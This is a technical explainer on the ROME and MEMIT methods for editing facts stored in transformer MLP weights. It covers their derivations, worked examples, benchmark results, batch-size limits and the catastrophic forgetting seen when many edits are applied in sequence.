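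$$L = \tfrac12 \|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives $\hat W K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. The old matrix satisfies $W K K^T = V K^T$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $V$ altogether. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^T$$

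Only $\Lambda$ is still unknown. Putting this $\hat W$ into the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the output required for the new fact and what the layer currently produces for the subject, and the denominator is a single number. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Meng and colleagues note that an earlier project posed the same constrained problem for convolutional networks and solved it by numerical optimization. For an ordinary matrix like $W_{out}$, the formula solves it directly.

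The derivation assumes that $W$ was already the best least-squares fit to some set of facts, although no one trained it that way. Gupta and colleagues dropped this assumption and looked for the $\hat W$ that changes the layer's current outputs as little as possible, minimizing $\|\hat W K - W K\|$ under the same constraint. They got the same update, so the formula works for any matrix, whatever it does in the network. Deriving ROME from a theory of memory is therefore not evidence that $W_{out}$ stores facts, and such evidence would have to come from how the edited model behaves.

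### What the key covariance does

$C$ determines how the change affects other keys. For any key $k$, the output moves by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for $k_*$. For every other key, the output moves in the same direction or its exact opposite, by an amount that depends on the fraction. Unwanted changes are therefore related to the edit. If another athlete's key is similar to Michael Jordan's, the edit also pushes that athlete's vector in the direction that changed Jordan's sport to baseball.

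A small case shows the role of $C$. Suppose that keys and values have two components and that $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns each key unchanged. The memory has used the key $(1,0)$ four times and $(0,1)$ once, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit should make the key $k_* = (1,1)$ return $(1,3)$. At present it returns $(1,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, and $\Lambda = (0,2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$. The change is

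$$\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns $(1,3)$ for $(1,1)$, as required. The output shifts by 0.4 for the heavily used key $(1,0)$ and by 1.6 for the little-used key $(0,1)$. If the calculation ignored $C$, the second row of the change would be $(1,1)$ and both outputs would shift by 1. The matrix would still return $(1,3)$ for $(1,1)$, but the total squared error over the five stored keys would be $4 \times 1^2 + 1^2 = 5$ instead of $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$.

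ROME makes the larger change to the weight matrix, though, with squared entries that add up to 2.72, compared with 2 for the change that ignores $C$. ROME minimizes the disturbance to the layer's outputs on typical keys, which may require a bigger change to the weights.

Nobody has a list of the keys stored in a real model, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They included every token, not only the names of subjects, so the estimate also reflects how the layer processes ordinary grammar. They could use an average instead of a sum because any constant factor in $C$ cancels in the formula. One estimate per layer serves all edits to that layer if $C$ has an inverse.

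$C$ protects the layer's typical use rather than any particular fact. A direction that is important for program code but rare in Wikipedia counts as little used, so ROME can disturb it. For any $C$, the fraction in the formula above approaches 1 as another subject's key approaches $k_*$, so if two subjects have almost identical keys, editing one also changes the other.

### From a sentence to a key and a value

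ROME needs vectors for a specific fact, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Paris", before it can apply the formula. Meng and colleagues obtain these vectors in two steps.

The key represents the subject. They run text ending in "Space Needle" through the model and record the vector that enters $W_{out}$ at the last subject token. Since this vector also depends on the words before the name, they put short random texts $x_j$, which the model itself generates, in front of the subject and average the results:

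$$k_* = \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^N k(x_j + s)$$

The paper's main text describes 50 such prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while the appendix describes 20, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10. The exact number seems to matter little. ROME's combined score on CounterFact stayed at 89.2 with 60 prefixes, though it fell to 86.1 with none.

The fit is exact for the averaged key, which may not occur in any actual prompt. In a given sentence, the layer's output will only be close to $v_*$.

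To find the value, they leave all weights unchanged and replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with an adjustable vector $z$. They then use gradient descent to find the $z$ that minimizes

$$\frac1N \sum_{j=1}^N -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

Here $P_z$ stands for the model's probabilities when $z$ is in place and $P$ for its normal ones. The first term rewards a high probability for "Paris" after the prompt $p$, again with random prefixes. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a" ($p'$), because the Space Needle should still be a tower after the edit moves it to Paris. Meng and colleagues call unwanted changes of this kind "essence drift".

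The drift penalty is necessary because the key can't depend on words that come after the subject. After the edit, the layer therefore produces roughly $v_*$ whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's location, height or architect. That one vector has to give Paris as the location and still let later layers retrieve the model's other facts about the tower. The objective tests the location directly, but tests those other facts only through the continuation of one short phrase.

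The penalty does not always succeed. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one generated passage described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Text generated by GPT-J after the same edit still described it as a game.

The search for $z$ runs for at most 20 steps and stops early once the objective falls to 0.05, which would correspond to a probability of about 95% for the new answer if the drift term were zero. The last step is to insert $k_*$ and $v_*$ into the formula and add the result to $W$. In GPT-2 XL, they edited layer 18, near the centre of the MLPs' effect in causal tracing. The edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

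### Results on zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two forms of fine-tuning. Both adjusted $W_{out}$ in one layer until the model gave the new answer, and one also kept each weight within a narrow range of its original value. They also tested two hypernetwork editors, KE (Knowledge Editor) and MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition). A hypernetwork is a separate network that learns to predict changes to the model's weights. It makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, but training it takes hours or days.

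On 10,000 zsRE records, ROME was good but not the best. After ROME's edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 88.1% of the rephrased ones. A version of MEND trained on zsRE reached 99.4% and 99.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6% and 82.1%, while the restricted form reached only 47.2% on rephrased questions. Specificity, measured on zsRE's unrelated control questions, barely differed between methods. All of them scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, and the unedited model scored 24.2%.

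The ranking changed on CounterFact, which includes neighbouring subjects. The table gives three percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, and the score is their harmonic mean.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Restricted fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
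| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KE trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Almost every method can make the model give the new answer to the original prompt, so efficacy alone does little to distinguish them. The other methods that changed the answer reliably failed in one of two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked on rephrased prompts but changed most answers about neighbouring subjects. Restricted fine-tuning changed fewer of those answers but often failed when the prompt was reworded. Training MEND on CounterFact raised its generalization to 97.0%, but the correct answer remained more likely than the new one for only 5.5% of the neighbour prompts.

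ROME generalized about as well as the trained hypernetworks and lost only 2.7 points of specificity compared with the unedited model. In GPT-J, on 2,000 records, it reached 99.1% generalization, and its specificity was 78.9%, compared with 83.0% before editing. Restricted fine-tuning of GPT-J had almost the same specificity, 78.6%, but only 47.9% generalization.

Dai and colleagues' method of editing knowledge neurons raised efficacy by only 6.5 points, which is further evidence against the claim that a few neurons store a fact.

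The table is good evidence that ROME makes precise single edits, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't, because both versions of fine-tuning trained on a single prompt at a time. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* blames this sort of set-up for the method's poor reputation. ROME also had the benefit of random prefixes, though these probably explain little of its lead, since it scored 86.1 without them.

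The result also holds for other models. Meng and colleagues obtained scores of 87.4 and 88.2 with two smaller GPT-2 models. Gupta and colleagues later tested single ROME edits on 1,000 CounterFact records and reported scores of 89.6 for GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for GPT-J and 91.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. All of these scores are for single edits, so they don't measure how well ROME performs over many edits.

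### Knowing a fact and repeating it

On the ROME project page, Meng and colleagues say that knowledge of a fact, unlike words repeated by rote, carries over to other contexts. Free text is a harder test of this than rephrased prompts. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, ROME's version of GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics. MEND's version placed Millikan in medicine too. The version edited with restricted fine-tuning generated one passage in which Curie developed vaccines and another in which he discovered radium.

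The volunteers who compared passages after 50 different edits agreed with the automatic scores. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from restricted fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues also wrote the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome into two copies of GPT-2 XL, one with ROME and the other by fine-tuning the attention weights of layer 33, where attention had its largest effect in their traces. Both models completed the original sentence with Rome. When asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with edited attention output that it is a symbol of France, while the ROME model output that it is the symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that late attention affects the choice of words and middle MLPs affect which facts the model associates with the subject. But the two edits also used different algorithms, so location alone may not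 explain the difference.

The details an edited model adds can be unreliable even when its free text is consistent with the edit. Nothing in the edit implies that Curie invented a vaccine, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models generate plausible new facts with no basis in evidence. After an edit changed Marián Hossa's sport from ice hockey to baseball, the model generated a complaint about his fastball and a claim that he was the first African-American in the big leagues.

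After a ROME edit, the model also gives the inserted fact a much higher probability than it usually gives a fact learned in training. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer on CounterFact a probability 4.8 points higher than the false one, on average. On the known facts used for causal tracing, it gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0%. After a ROME edit, the false answer led the true one by 97.9 points on the edited prompt and 62.7 points on rephrased prompts.

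The excess is also visible in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for single ROME edits without access to the original matrix. They used singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest pointed in nearly the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the rank-one matrices.

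Removing the largest component therefore often undid an edit in GPT-2 XL. Youssef and colleagues found that the model returned to its original next token in 87.1% of 310 cases. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, removing the largest component worked in only 5.5% of cases, but removing the 15 largest raised the share to 80.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the best result was 62.9%.

So although ROME disturbs typical outputs as little as its formula allows, one new fact can become the most prominent direction in a matrix that the model also uses for everything else. Some single ROME edits are large enough to destroy a model's general language ability.

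## Writing thousands of facts at once

Before MEMIT, researchers had edited at most a few dozen facts in one model. In 2021, Hase and colleagues found that the hypernetwork KE failed beyond a few edits, and they raised the number to 10 with a better training objective. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues reached 75 with an editor called SERAC, which leaves the original weights unchanged and sends edited facts through separate parameters. MEMIT changes the model's own weights, and Meng and colleagues tested it on lists of up to 10,000 facts.

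### Old and new facts in one least-squares problem

ROME fits its one new fact exactly. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that with thousands of facts, exact requirements would probably conflict or badly damage the model. MEMIT therefore doesn't require an exact fit. It adds the new facts to the same least-squares memory as the old ones, which may reproduce any of them imperfectly.

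Let the columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ be the old keys and values, and the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ to the original matrix $W_0$ that minimizes the total squared error on both:

$$\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|(W_0+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The best least-squares matrix satisfies the normal equations, which for a single set of pairs are $WKK^T = VK^T$. With both sets they become

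$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = V_0K_0^T + V_1K_1^T$$

Meng and colleagues again assume that the original matrix was already the best fit to the old facts, so that $W_0K_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$. Subtracting this equation removes the old values, which nobody knows:

$$\Delta(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = V_1K_1^T - W_0K_1K_1^T = (V_1 - W_0K_1)K_1^T$$

The matrix $R = V_1 - W_0K_1$ has one column for each new fact, which is the gap between the output the fact requires and the output the layer gives now. With $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$, the solution is

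$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The term $K_1K_1^T$, which ROME's formula doesn't have, accounts for overlap among the new keys. Suppose two athletes have similar keys, and the list of edits changes both to baseball players. The correction for each athlete also moves the other, so two full corrections could push both too far. The extra term scales the corrections down to compensate. The matrix to invert is the same size for 10,000 facts as for one, because its size depends on the length of a key.

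### How much the old facts count

Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from keys collected on Wikipedia text, as they did for ROME. Such a sample gives the average of $kk^T$ but not the sum over all stored memories, so they multiply the average by a chosen factor:

$$C_0 = \lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

The factor $\lambda$ cancels in ROME, but in MEMIT it sets the balance between preserving old facts and learning new ones. A sum over $n$ keys is $n$ times their average, so $\lambda$ acts as the number of old memories. MEMIT uses $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for GPT-J, which in effect treats the layer as a store of 15,000 average memories, and $\lambda = 20{,}000$ for GPT-NeoX.

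The two-component memory from the derivation of ROME shows the effect. $W_0$ is the identity matrix, and the memory has used the key $(1,0)$ four times and $(0,1)$ once. The edit should make the key $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$ instead of $(1,1)$, so the residual is $(0,2)$. Then

$$C_0 + k_*k_*^T = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac19\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.22 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}$$

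The edited matrix returns $(1, 2.11)$ for the key $(1,1)$, so the answer has moved by 1.11 of the required 2. But the outputs for the two old keys shift by 0.22 and 0.89, compared with 0.4 and 1.6 under ROME. The squared error is 0.99 over the five stored memories, down from 3.2 with ROME, and 0.79 on the new fact. No other matrix has a lower sum of these two errors.

In this example $\lambda$ is 5, the number of stored memories. If it were 50, the answer would move by only 0.22, and if it were 0.5, by 1.85. For a single fact, MEMIT's change is simply ROME's change multiplied by

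$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad \text{where} \quad s = k_*^T C_0^{-1} k_*$$

Here $s$ is 1.25 and the multiplier is 0.56. The quantity $s$ is large when the new key points in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, so a single new fact can come close to its target even though the calculation weighs it against 15,000 old memories.

When Meng and colleagues increased $\lambda$ in GPT-J, specificity and fluency rose steadily, while efficacy and generalization fell. The combined score was highest at a $\lambda$ of around 10,000. With a fixed $\lambda$, the balance between new facts and old memories also shifts as the list gets longer. 100 new facts weigh little against 15,000 old memories, but 10,000 weigh almost as much. Large batches should therefore reduce specificity more.

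### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME edits one layer, whereas MEMIT spreads the change across all the layers that causal tracing identified (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX). Meng and colleagues cite an earlier observation that edits are more robust when the weight changes are small.

The first stage finds a target vector for each fact. If $L$ is the last layer to be edited and $h_i^L$ is the hidden state there at the last subject token of fact $i$, the target is $z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i$. Gradient descent looks for the $\delta_i$ that minimizes

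$$\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^P -\log P_{z_i}[o_i \mid x_j + p(s_i, r_i)]$$

where $P_{z_i}$ stands for the model's probabilities with the target in place of the hidden state, and the $x_j$ are $P$ random prefixes, as in ROME. Unlike ROME, which searches for the output of a single MLP, MEMIT needs a target for the whole hidden state because several MLPs will produce it together. The objective in the MEMIT paper doesn't include ROME's penalty against "essence drift". A cap on the length of $\delta_i$ keeps the target near the original state instead: at most three quarters of the length of $h_i^L$ in GPT-J and three tenths in GPT-NeoX.

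The second stage edits the layers from the lowest to the highest. At layer $l$, MEMIT computes the keys of all the facts and measures how far each hidden state at layer $L$ still is from its target. The layer then receives a share of that gap as its residual:

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

In GPT-J, layer 3 receives 1/6 of the gap, layer 4 receives 1/5 of what remains, and layers 5, 6 and 7 receive 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 of what remains at each step. Layer 8 receives the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each update because changing one layer alters the inputs to every later layer, which changes their keys and the remaining gaps.

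If every layer delivered its full share and later layers passed it on unchanged, each would close one sixth of the original gap. The soft fit delivers less than each layer's full share, but the layers above can make up part of the shortfall. If each layer achieved only 56% of its assigned change, as in the small example, one layer alone would leave 44% of the gap, while six layers using these shares would leave 18%.

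Meng and colleagues tested this design on five sets of layers. Editing more layers within the range with strong causal effects improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late MLP layers gave considerably worse results, as did editing early or late attention modules.

### Results for 10,000 facts

The comparison included three other methods. The first was fine-tuning a single layer of GPT-J with weight decay, a penalty meant to limit forgetting. Meng and colleagues tuned its strength specifically for 10,000 edits. The second was MEND, a hypernetwork editor, and the third was ROME, which they ran 10,000 times in sequence.

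The first test inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

After MEMIT's edits, the model gave the new answer as its top prediction for nearly all the original questions and about nine in ten of the rephrased ones. Its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed. Making 10,000 edits with ROME damaged the model so badly that it answered fewer than 1% of the unrelated questions correctly. Plain fine-tuning did much better than ROME and MEND. Meng and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning applying the objective only once.

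The second test inserted 10,000 false statements from CounterFact, and included GPT-NeoX. The score is again the harmonic mean of the three percentages.

| Model and method | Score | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
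| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edit | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 | 29.3 |
| MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 36.9 |

MEMIT's specificity in GPT-J fell by 9.8 points, from 83.5 to 73.7, meaning that the model preferred the false object for 26.3% of the neighbour prompts, up from 16.5%. The loss in GPT-NeoX was similar, at 10.8 points. On zsRE, where the control questions are unrelated to the edited facts, GPT-J lost only 0.4 points. MEMIT therefore does noticeable damage to facts near the edited ones but has little effect on distant ones.

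Fine-tuning ranks second by harmonic mean, but that score leaves out fluency. The fine-tuned model had learned to prefer the right words after the test prompts, but the entropy of its text fell from 622.4 to 293.9, which Meng and colleagues describe as complete generation failure.

ROME's three percentages are all close to 50, which is what choosing at random between the two objects would give. After ROME's edits, the model was probably generating varied nonsense, because the reference score of 3.3 means that passages about the edited subjects had almost nothing in common with articles about the new objects. That would explain why its fluency score is nearly normal at 589.6, since the score measures entropy and can't detect varied nonsense. MEND's results are close to those of the unedited model because at this scale its edits hardly changed anything.

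MEMIT took 7.44 hours to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J. Finding the target vectors took 6.54 of those hours because the implementation searched for them one at a time, though the searches are independent and could run in parallel. The weight updates took the remaining 0.90 hours, mostly for inverting large matrices. ROME took 12.29 hours, and its edits must be made one after another. Fine-tuning took 29 minutes, and MEND took 98 seconds, not counting the time to train its hypernetwork.

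### From one fact to 10,000

Meng and colleagues also inserted CounterFact lists of 17 lengths, from one fact to 10,000, into GPT-J. MEND worked for one fact, declined rapidly at 6, and lost all efficacy before 1,000. ROME performed well up to 10 facts and degraded from 32 on. For short lists, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity. Meng and colleagues think this is because ROME fits each new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimizes an error.

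These curves don't show which formula is better, because they compare MEMIT editing six layers in a single batch with ROME editing one layer in a long sequence. Gupta and colleagues separated these factors by applying both formulas to one layer and inserting one fact at a time, using a more stable implementation of ROME. MEMIT equalled ROME's score in GPT-J and scored less than 0.1 points lower in GPT-2 XL. Generalization was also almost identical, which counts against the idea that an exact fit makes ROME's edits more robust to rephrasing. Only the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 fit that idea, with 96.7% generalization for ROME and 91.7% for MEMIT. Even there, the difference nearly vanished when Gupta and colleagues spread both methods' edits over several layers.

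### Which facts are hard to write

CounterFact mixes many relations, and some are harder to edit than others. Meng and colleagues took the 27 relations with at least 300 records and edited 300 facts of one relation at a time. MEMIT had a higher overall score than fine-tuning and MEND for every relation, but all the methods had difficulty changing the sport an athlete plays. MEMIT gained generalization but lost specificity on that relation and on the one linking products to the companies that own them. One possible reason is that athletes have similar keys, so editing one also affects the others, though Meng and colleagues did not test this.

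"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" also tests whether a varied list is harder to write than a uniform one. It mixes facts from two relations that share the same kind of subject, the same kind of object, both, or neither. For example, it pairs a person's citizenship with a country's official language, or with the person's place of work. In all four cases, MEMIT's performance on the mixed list was close to its average on the two relations separately. These lists had at most 700 facts, so the result may not hold for 10,000.

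Edits to several facts about the same subject can also interfere with each other, though this is less obvious. Because the key represents only the subject, Michael Jordan's sport and his citizenship have practically the same key. The rule against conflicting requests allows both edits because their relations differ. But each fact has its own target vector, and a matrix can't return two different outputs for one key. The least-squares solution is therefore a compromise between the two targets.

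Two small demonstrations in the MEMIT paper used true statements instead of false ones. After the United States elections of 8 November 2022, Meng and colleagues wrote the new members of Congress and governors into GPT-J. The edited model reached 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. They then collected 289 stars in 18 constellations from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and wrote each star's constellation into GPT-J. The model's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%, but it still got about 40 of the stars wrong.

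### A common objective for ROME and MEMIT

Gupta and colleagues showed that ROME and MEMIT solve two versions of one problem. Both try to leave the layer's outputs for the old keys as they were and to produce new outputs for the new keys. MEMIT minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$\lambda\|\hat W K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

In this notation, $K_0K_0^T$ is the unweighted covariance. ROME minimizes the first error alone, on the condition that the second is zero.

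ROME's condition covers one fact, but the same calculation works for a list. Gupta and colleagues called the result EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing algorithm for Transformers). It requires $\hat W k_i = v_i$ for every new fact, and the solution is

$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^TC_0^{-1}$$

For a single fact, EMMET's update is the same as ROME's. For a batch, EMMET has to invert the matrix $D = K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1$, which has one row and one column per fact. The inverse exists only if no new key is a weighted sum of the others. Gupta and colleagues found that $D$ was often ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest, so inverting it magnifies small numerical errors.

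In the small memory, an exact fit can greatly change old outputs when two keys are similar. Suppose the first request is still that the key $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$, and a second request requires the similar key $(1, 1.1)$ to keep its present output. Meeting both conditions exactly forces the second row of $\Delta$ to be $(22, -20)$. The output for the old key $(1,0)$ then shifts by 22, although the edit only had to move one answer by 2. MEMIT's formula gives the row $(0.15, 0.53)$, which moves the outputs for the two similar keys by 0.68 and 0.73. It fits neither request, but it does little harm to the old memories.

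Gupta and colleagues stabilized the calculation by replacing $D$ with $D + 0.1I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, this changes the row to $(0.37, 0.53)$, which is close to MEMIT's compromise and no longer satisfies either condition exactly.

With this adjustment, EMMET handled batches of up to 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2, and performed very similarly to MEMIT. In Llama-2, MEMIT did slightly better when editing one layer, and EMMET did slightly better when editing several. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact edits would do less damage to the model's other abilities. They tested Llama-2 on four language tasks, including judging sentiment and recognizing paraphrases, after each of five separate batches of 256 facts. Both methods lowered its scores by similar amounts.

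Gupta and colleagues suggest that exactness brings no benefit because a key is only an average over many contexts, so fitting it perfectly achieves little. The algebra offers a simpler explanation. A matrix identity that Liu and colleagues use in their comparison of editing methods gives, for any $\alpha > 0$,

$$R\,(K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1 + \alpha I)^{-1}K_1^TC_0^{-1} = RK_1^T(K_1K_1^T + \alpha C_0)^{-1}$$

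The left side is EMMET with the adjustment, and the right side is MEMIT with $C_0$ multiplied by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, EMMET is therefore the MEMIT formula with one tenth of the weight on old memories. This also explains why Gupta and colleagues found that both methods reach the same best score but EMMET needs a larger preservation weight to get there. If the constraints were really exact, the weight would cancel and have no effect.

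In some models, an exact fit is impossible for the largest batches. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 components, so at most 6,400 keys can be independent. For a batch of 10,000, $D$ therefore has no inverse, and the calculation is possible only with the added term. EMMET's results at that size are evidence about soft constraints, and they don't show how well exact ones would work, even for somewhat smaller batches.

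### How large a batch can be

The number of facts MEMIT can edit in one batch depends heavily on the model. When Gupta and colleagues used it on a single layer, it worked for batches of up to 256 facts in Llama-2, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, spreading the change over several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2. They found GPT-J easier to edit than the others and warned that it is not the best model for judging editing methods. Most of MEMIT's published results come from GPT-J.

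*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* tested the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 with batches of 16 to 4,096 facts in a single layer. As the batches grew, specificity fell most and efficacy fell least, so the model kept giving the new answers but got related subjects wrong more often, as GPT-J did after 10,000 edits. Generalization rose sharply between 16 and 64 facts, for reasons that remain unclear, and then declined. MEMIT and EMMET again showed similar trends.

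*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) reports that MEMIT's results on zsRE dropped noticeably between batches of 100 and 500 facts, whereas IntAttn-Edit still had 92.1% success at 500. The comparison isn't neutral, because the paper introduces IntAttn-Edit. Still, a decline by 500 facts is hard to reconcile with 96.7% efficacy for 10,000 unless the model and the settings matter a great deal.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) compared MEMIT with methods that place the new facts in the prompt, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two test sets that measure the wider consequences of an edit, the prompt-based methods did better for small batches of edits, but MEMIT lost less of its performance as the batches grew. The researchers hadn't tuned how many facts the prompt-based system retrieves for a question, so better settings might narrow the gap.

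Later experiments have not exceeded the scale Meng and colleagues reached in 2022. Gupta and colleagues edited at most 10,000 facts, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also tested at most 10,000 edits, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, though they write that batch editing can support tens of thousands. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, is still the largest model in any of these studies. Fei and colleagues give a figure of 100,000 facts in the title of their 2025 paper on a system called NeuralDB, but Liu and colleagues class it with the methods that use an external store and leave the original weights unchanged.

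Tests by Liu and colleagues extend the original result to a more recent model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. A single batch of 10,000 CounterFact edits still worked, and the model could still classify the sentiment of a sentence. When Liu and colleagues applied MEMIT to the facts one at a time, both the success of the edits and the model's sentiment classification had collapsed by 2,000 edits.

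## Why a model breaks when edits arrive one after another

The collapse of sequential MEMIT in Llama-3 is not an isolated case. Early evaluations rarely revealed such failures because most tested one edit at a time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) instead wrote CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one by one. As the edits accumulated, they tested whether new edits worked, how many earlier edits each model had lost, and how well it still performed ordinary language tasks.

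### Gradual forgetting, then sudden failure

Gupta and colleagues tested ROME on four random lists of 1,000 facts, with no subject repeated within a list. At first, almost every new edit succeeded. But answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse, and the model slowly lost earlier edits, even though the later ones concerned other subjects.

Then the model failed abruptly after about 100 edits on one list and about 1,000 on another. It lost most of its earlier edits at once, and new edits began to fail. Given the prompt "The language used by people in Kentucky is", GPT-J repeated the word "Finnish" over and over.

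The language tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. Scores on all four fell to zero at the point of failure, and often declined well before it. Testing only the newest edit would have shown ROME working almost perfectly until the model failed.

When Gupta and colleagues inserted facts one at a time, MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. It failed after about 1,400 edits in GPT-J and 4,000 in GPT-2 XL, and until then it lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. GPT-J kept its language abilities up to the failure, but GPT-2 XL stopped recognizing paraphrases long before. GPT-J failed after fewer edits even though it tolerates larger batches than GPT-2 XL, so the number of facts a model can take in one batch is a poor guide to how many it can take in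 sequence.

In the same comparison, MEND lost all its earlier edits within the first 100. Restricted fine-tuning never failed abruptly, but it retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time.

Gupta and colleagues measured how far the edited weights had moved from their original values. With ROME, the distance grew slowly during the gradual phase and jumped at the sudden failure. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training adapts a transformer's layers to one another, so if one changes enough, the others can no longer use its output. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a single edit moves the weights so far.

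### Edits that disable a model on their own

To find out whether ROME's sudden failure depended on earlier edits, Gupta and colleagues took the facts at which it had failed and wrote each into a fresh model. A single one of these "disabling edits" was enough to ruin the model, so the earlier edits were not the cause. On average, a disabling edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. With MEMIT, the fact that triggered the failure did not ruin the model when it was edited first, so MEMIT's failure depends on accumulated changes.

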